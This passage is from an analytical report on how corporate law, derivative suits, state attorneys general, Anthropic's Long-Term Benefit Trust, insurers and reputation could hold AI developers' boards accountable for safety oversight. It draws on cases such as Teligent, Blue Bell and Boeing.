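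Selling shares to the public creates many more potential plaintiffs, but generally only for later events. Delaware requires a shareholder who brings a derivative suit to have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong. People who first bought Anthropic's shares when trading began in November 2026 therefore can't bring one over how its board handled that summer's break-ins, although earlier investors can.

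Directors have more protection in Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated. A Baker Botts partner told Bloomberg Law for *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that state law presumes directors acted in good faith, and that a plaintiff must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas also lets listed companies require a shareholder to own up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, which would be $30 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion. Nevada's statute has a similar presumption and requires similar proof.

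A board that knowingly lets the company break the law could create liability in Delaware, Texas and Nevada alike. The states differ more when no law covers the danger. Delaware judges have left open whether ignoring such a danger can be disloyal, but a plaintiff in Texas or Nevada would struggle to call it a knowing violation of any law.

### Recent rulings

Shareholders did fairly well in Delaware between September 2025 and August 2026, at least among the cases that attracted lawyers' attention.

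| Case | Date | Main allegation | Ruling before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teligent | September 2025 | The board had no system for overseeing compliance with drug rules. | Most claims went ahead. |
| Regions | September 2025 | Directors let the bank keep charging illegal fees. | The suit went ahead. |
| eXp World Holdings | January 2026 | Leaders failed to deal with alleged sexual assaults by the company's top estate agents. | The suit went ahead. |
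| B. Riley | March 2026 | Directors failed to oversee investments that went bad. | The judge dismissed the suit. |
| Boeing | August 2026 | Directors ignored signs of manufacturing problems. | The judge dismissed the suit. |

The case of Teligent, a drug company, is the most instructive for an AI developer. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) describes allegations that for years the board had no committee responsible for complying with Food and Drug Administration rules and did not require managers to report problems to it. Managers did pass on some of the agency's warning letters, but the court held that a board can't leave it to managers to decide whether and when to report.

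Yet the court dismissed the claim that Teligent's directors had ignored red flags, because the directors seemed not to have understood how serious the letters were. The company's poor reporting helped them against this claim but exposed them to the other. The court also let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who were responsible for compliance, but not against the chief financial officer, who wasn't.

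The plaintiff in Teligent was an administrator who had taken over the bankrupt company's legal claims. Unlike a shareholder, the administrator did not have to show that asking the old board to sue would be futile. Bonadurer adds that the court judged the allegations by a more lenient standard. If a disaster bankrupted an AI developer, its former directors could face a plaintiff with the same advantages.

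Oversight suits are rarely based on sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026), so the eXp ruling suggests that judges will apply the duty of oversight outside the usual fields of product safety and finance. But the judge in the B. Riley case, Marchner v. Riley, dismissed the suit on March 30 (Counsel Stack, *Court of Chancery of Delaware*). Sidley Austin, in a memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), interprets that decision as a refusal to second-guess poor investments, especially when loosely connected outsiders committed the alleged wrongdoing.

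AI companies may try to use that reasoning when criminals misuse a model. The argument would be weaker for them because the developer supplies the tool and may have promised in its safety framework to prevent that misuse.

### The Blue Bell trial

The 2019 decision in Marchand v. Barnhill only allowed the suit over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream to continue. A special committee of the board then investigated and decided that the company should pursue the claims itself. In 2024, the committee handed the case back to the estate of Jack Marchand, the shareholder who had sued and who had died two years earlier. The trial opened on February 24, 2026, 11 years after the outbreak.

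Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports testimony from Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's vice president of operations. He said the company began testing finished products after the US Army, a large customer, complained about bacteria. In 2011 the tests found possible listeria. Kollman said the chief executive at the time then stopped further tests and put the products on sale.

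Paul Kruse, who ran Blue Bell from 2004 and had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the outbreak, defended the company's practices. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports that he described regular reviews of inspection reports and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes. The judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, pressed the company's leaders on what they had known about the danger and when, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026).

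Kollman's account is much stronger evidence against the chief executive than against the outside directors, who may never have heard about the 2011 tests. The outside directors' liability depends mainly on whether they made a good-faith effort to learn about food safety. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted in April that the directors would probably win, though it said their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

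Cook does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. His decision could be the first after a full trial to establish what evidence is enough to prove bad faith. If the directors win a case with three deaths and no food-safety committee, other boards will have less reason to fear a trial. Whatever he decides, enforcement this slow is a poor deterrent for AI companies, which release new models every few months.

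### What the first Boeing suit achieved

In 2021, Boeing's directors settled the derivative suit over the two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, one of the largest settlements ever in such a suit. Their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

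The company had already made other changes after the crashes, including a new safety organisation that reported to the board's safety committee and to Boeing's chief engineer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Less than two years after the court approved the settlement, the door plug blew out. The reforms did not prevent this, but the reporting they produced helped the directors win the second suit.

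The money from a derivative suit goes to the company, so the families of the 346 people who died in the crashes had to bring their own claims. The $237.5 million Boeing recovered was a small part of the billions of dollars that Yim and colleagues say it paid in fines and settlements.

Bloomberg Law reports that other oversight suits settled for $190 million at Meta, over the misuse of Facebook users' data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and $111 million at Cencora (formerly AmerisourceBergen), over its opioid shipments. Suits that survive a motion to dismiss can therefore be expensive, even though no judge in these cases found after a trial that the directors had acted in bad faith.

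### The suit against Alphabet's directors

In November 2026 a shareholder filed a derivative suit in a federal court in California accusing Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The shareholder alleges that Google is misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, and that this has led to a costly "tidal wave of litigation". The suit concerns copyright and biometric data, not the risk that a model could help cause a catastrophe.

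In May, for example, the law firm Loevy & Loevy (2026) filed a class action for clients including broadcast journalists and audiobook narrators. They allege that Google extracted their voiceprints from recordings to build products such as Gemini Live.

Shareholders can bring an oversight claim over copyright or biometric data more easily than over catastrophic risk, because they can point to a legal rule and a loss. Statutes protect copyright and, in some states, biometric data, and people whose rights a company violates can make it pay. But the claims against Google are still unproven, and courts have not settled when training a model on copyrighted work is illegal. Directors who relied on a lawyer's reasonable view that it was lawful would have a good defense against a claim of bad faith.

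### Dangers that fall on the public

A derivative suit compensates the company for its own losses, so it is a weak defence against risks that other people bear. A company worth $100 billion might earn an extra $3 billion a year by skipping a safeguard, while running a 1% annual risk of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the public $1 trillion. That risk costs shareholders an average of $1 billion a year, so they still profit from the gamble, but it costs the public an average of $10 billion a year.

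There is also about a 90% chance that the disaster will not happen within ten years. In that case, the company would have suffered no corporate trauma, and shareholders who had grown richer would have little to sue over. If the disaster did happen, a bankruptcy administrator might sue the directors, and people the company had harmed could share in the proceeds as creditors. But a settlement as large as Boeing's would cover about 0.02% of the public's loss.

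The objection is weaker when the gamble is illegal, because directors who approve it risk a Massey claim. Something else has to restrain directors when the gamble is legal.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic would find it much harder to justify that gamble, because they must also weigh the public's losses. But members of the public can't sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Under Delaware's statute, the directors owe them no duty, and only shareholders can enforce the requirement to balance interests.

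Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares are listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. A pension fund could easily meet the $2 million threshold at Anthropic. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would cost $10 billion.

A shareholder who qualifies could ask a court to block a dangerous release before anyone is hurt. The shareholder would probably lose if the directors had discussed the danger, because the statute protects an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The suit would have a better chance if the minutes showed that the directors had never considered the public.

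### The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI

In October 2025, as a condition of its restructuring, OpenAI made formal commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The central one, SecurityWeek reports, is that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations. The attorneys general don't need to own shares or show that OpenAI lost money to take action.

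Zico Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that his Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI already had. They also give two outside officials, the attorneys general, a reason to ask whether the company respects those powers. If OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection to protect its revenue, either attorney general could demand an explanation and, if the answer showed a broken commitment, go to court.

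But an attorney general has to find out first, and the committee's proceedings are confidential. The attorneys general could ask for a private report whenever the committee requests a delay and managers resist. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members take them seriously, or could be just words on paper. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws. These agreements bind only OpenAI, so they give neither attorney general power over Anthropic, Google or SpaceX.

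### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees who elect four of Anthropic's seven directors can act on much weaker evidence than a court would need. If they learned that directors had ignored a warning, they could ask for an explanation, request an outside review of the relevant Risk Report and decline to re-elect those directors. They would not need to prove bad faith or wait for harm. Because the trustees have no financial stake in the company, they would not profit from a gamble that enriches shareholders at the public's expense.

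Nothing obliges Anthropic's trustees to use their powers, and a member of the public can't make them. They also depend on Anthropic for most of their information. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, it is least secure when trustees want to stop something the rest of the company wants to do, which is when it matters most. The trustees could make overruling them harder by publishing their reasons whenever they replace a director over safety or lose a dispute with the company.

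### Insurers and reputation

Insurers pay for many oversight settlements, partly because Delaware law doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for settling a derivative suit. This weakens deterrence because the directors don't pay the settlements themselves. Policies usually stop covering deliberate wrongdoing once a final court ruling establishes it, so shareholders and directors both have a reason to settle before a judge decides whether anyone acted in bad faith.

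Blue Bell is an exception. Food Safety News' *Blue Bell's insurance carriers do not have to pay* (2022) reported a judge's ruling that year that the company's insurers did not have to pay for losses from the outbreak. This left the company to bear a separate $60 million settlement with shareholders. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) links the lack of cover to the directors' decision to go to trial.

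Before renewing a policy, an insurer could ask an AI developer for its list of incidents, its rules for reporting to the board and proof that its fixes had worked. If the answers were poor, the insurer could charge more or refuse cover. But it would do this to limit its own losses, and under a policy with a $300 million limit, it would be exposed to the same $300 million whether the public lost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

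Outside directors who have careers elsewhere may care more about their reputations than about damages. Boeing's directors won in court in August 2026, but Yim and colleagues mention a documentary then on television that accused the company of ignoring safety problems for years. Customers can leave, and shareholders can vote against a director, though Anthropic's founders can outvote the others.

Fear of embarrassment pushes a board to act on a warning only if people are likely to find out that the board ignored it, and it can also tempt a board to keep a problem quiet. A director who thinks colleagues are ignoring a warning can ask for a vote, have a dissent recorded in the minutes and, if the board still does nothing, resign and tell the rest of the board why in writing.
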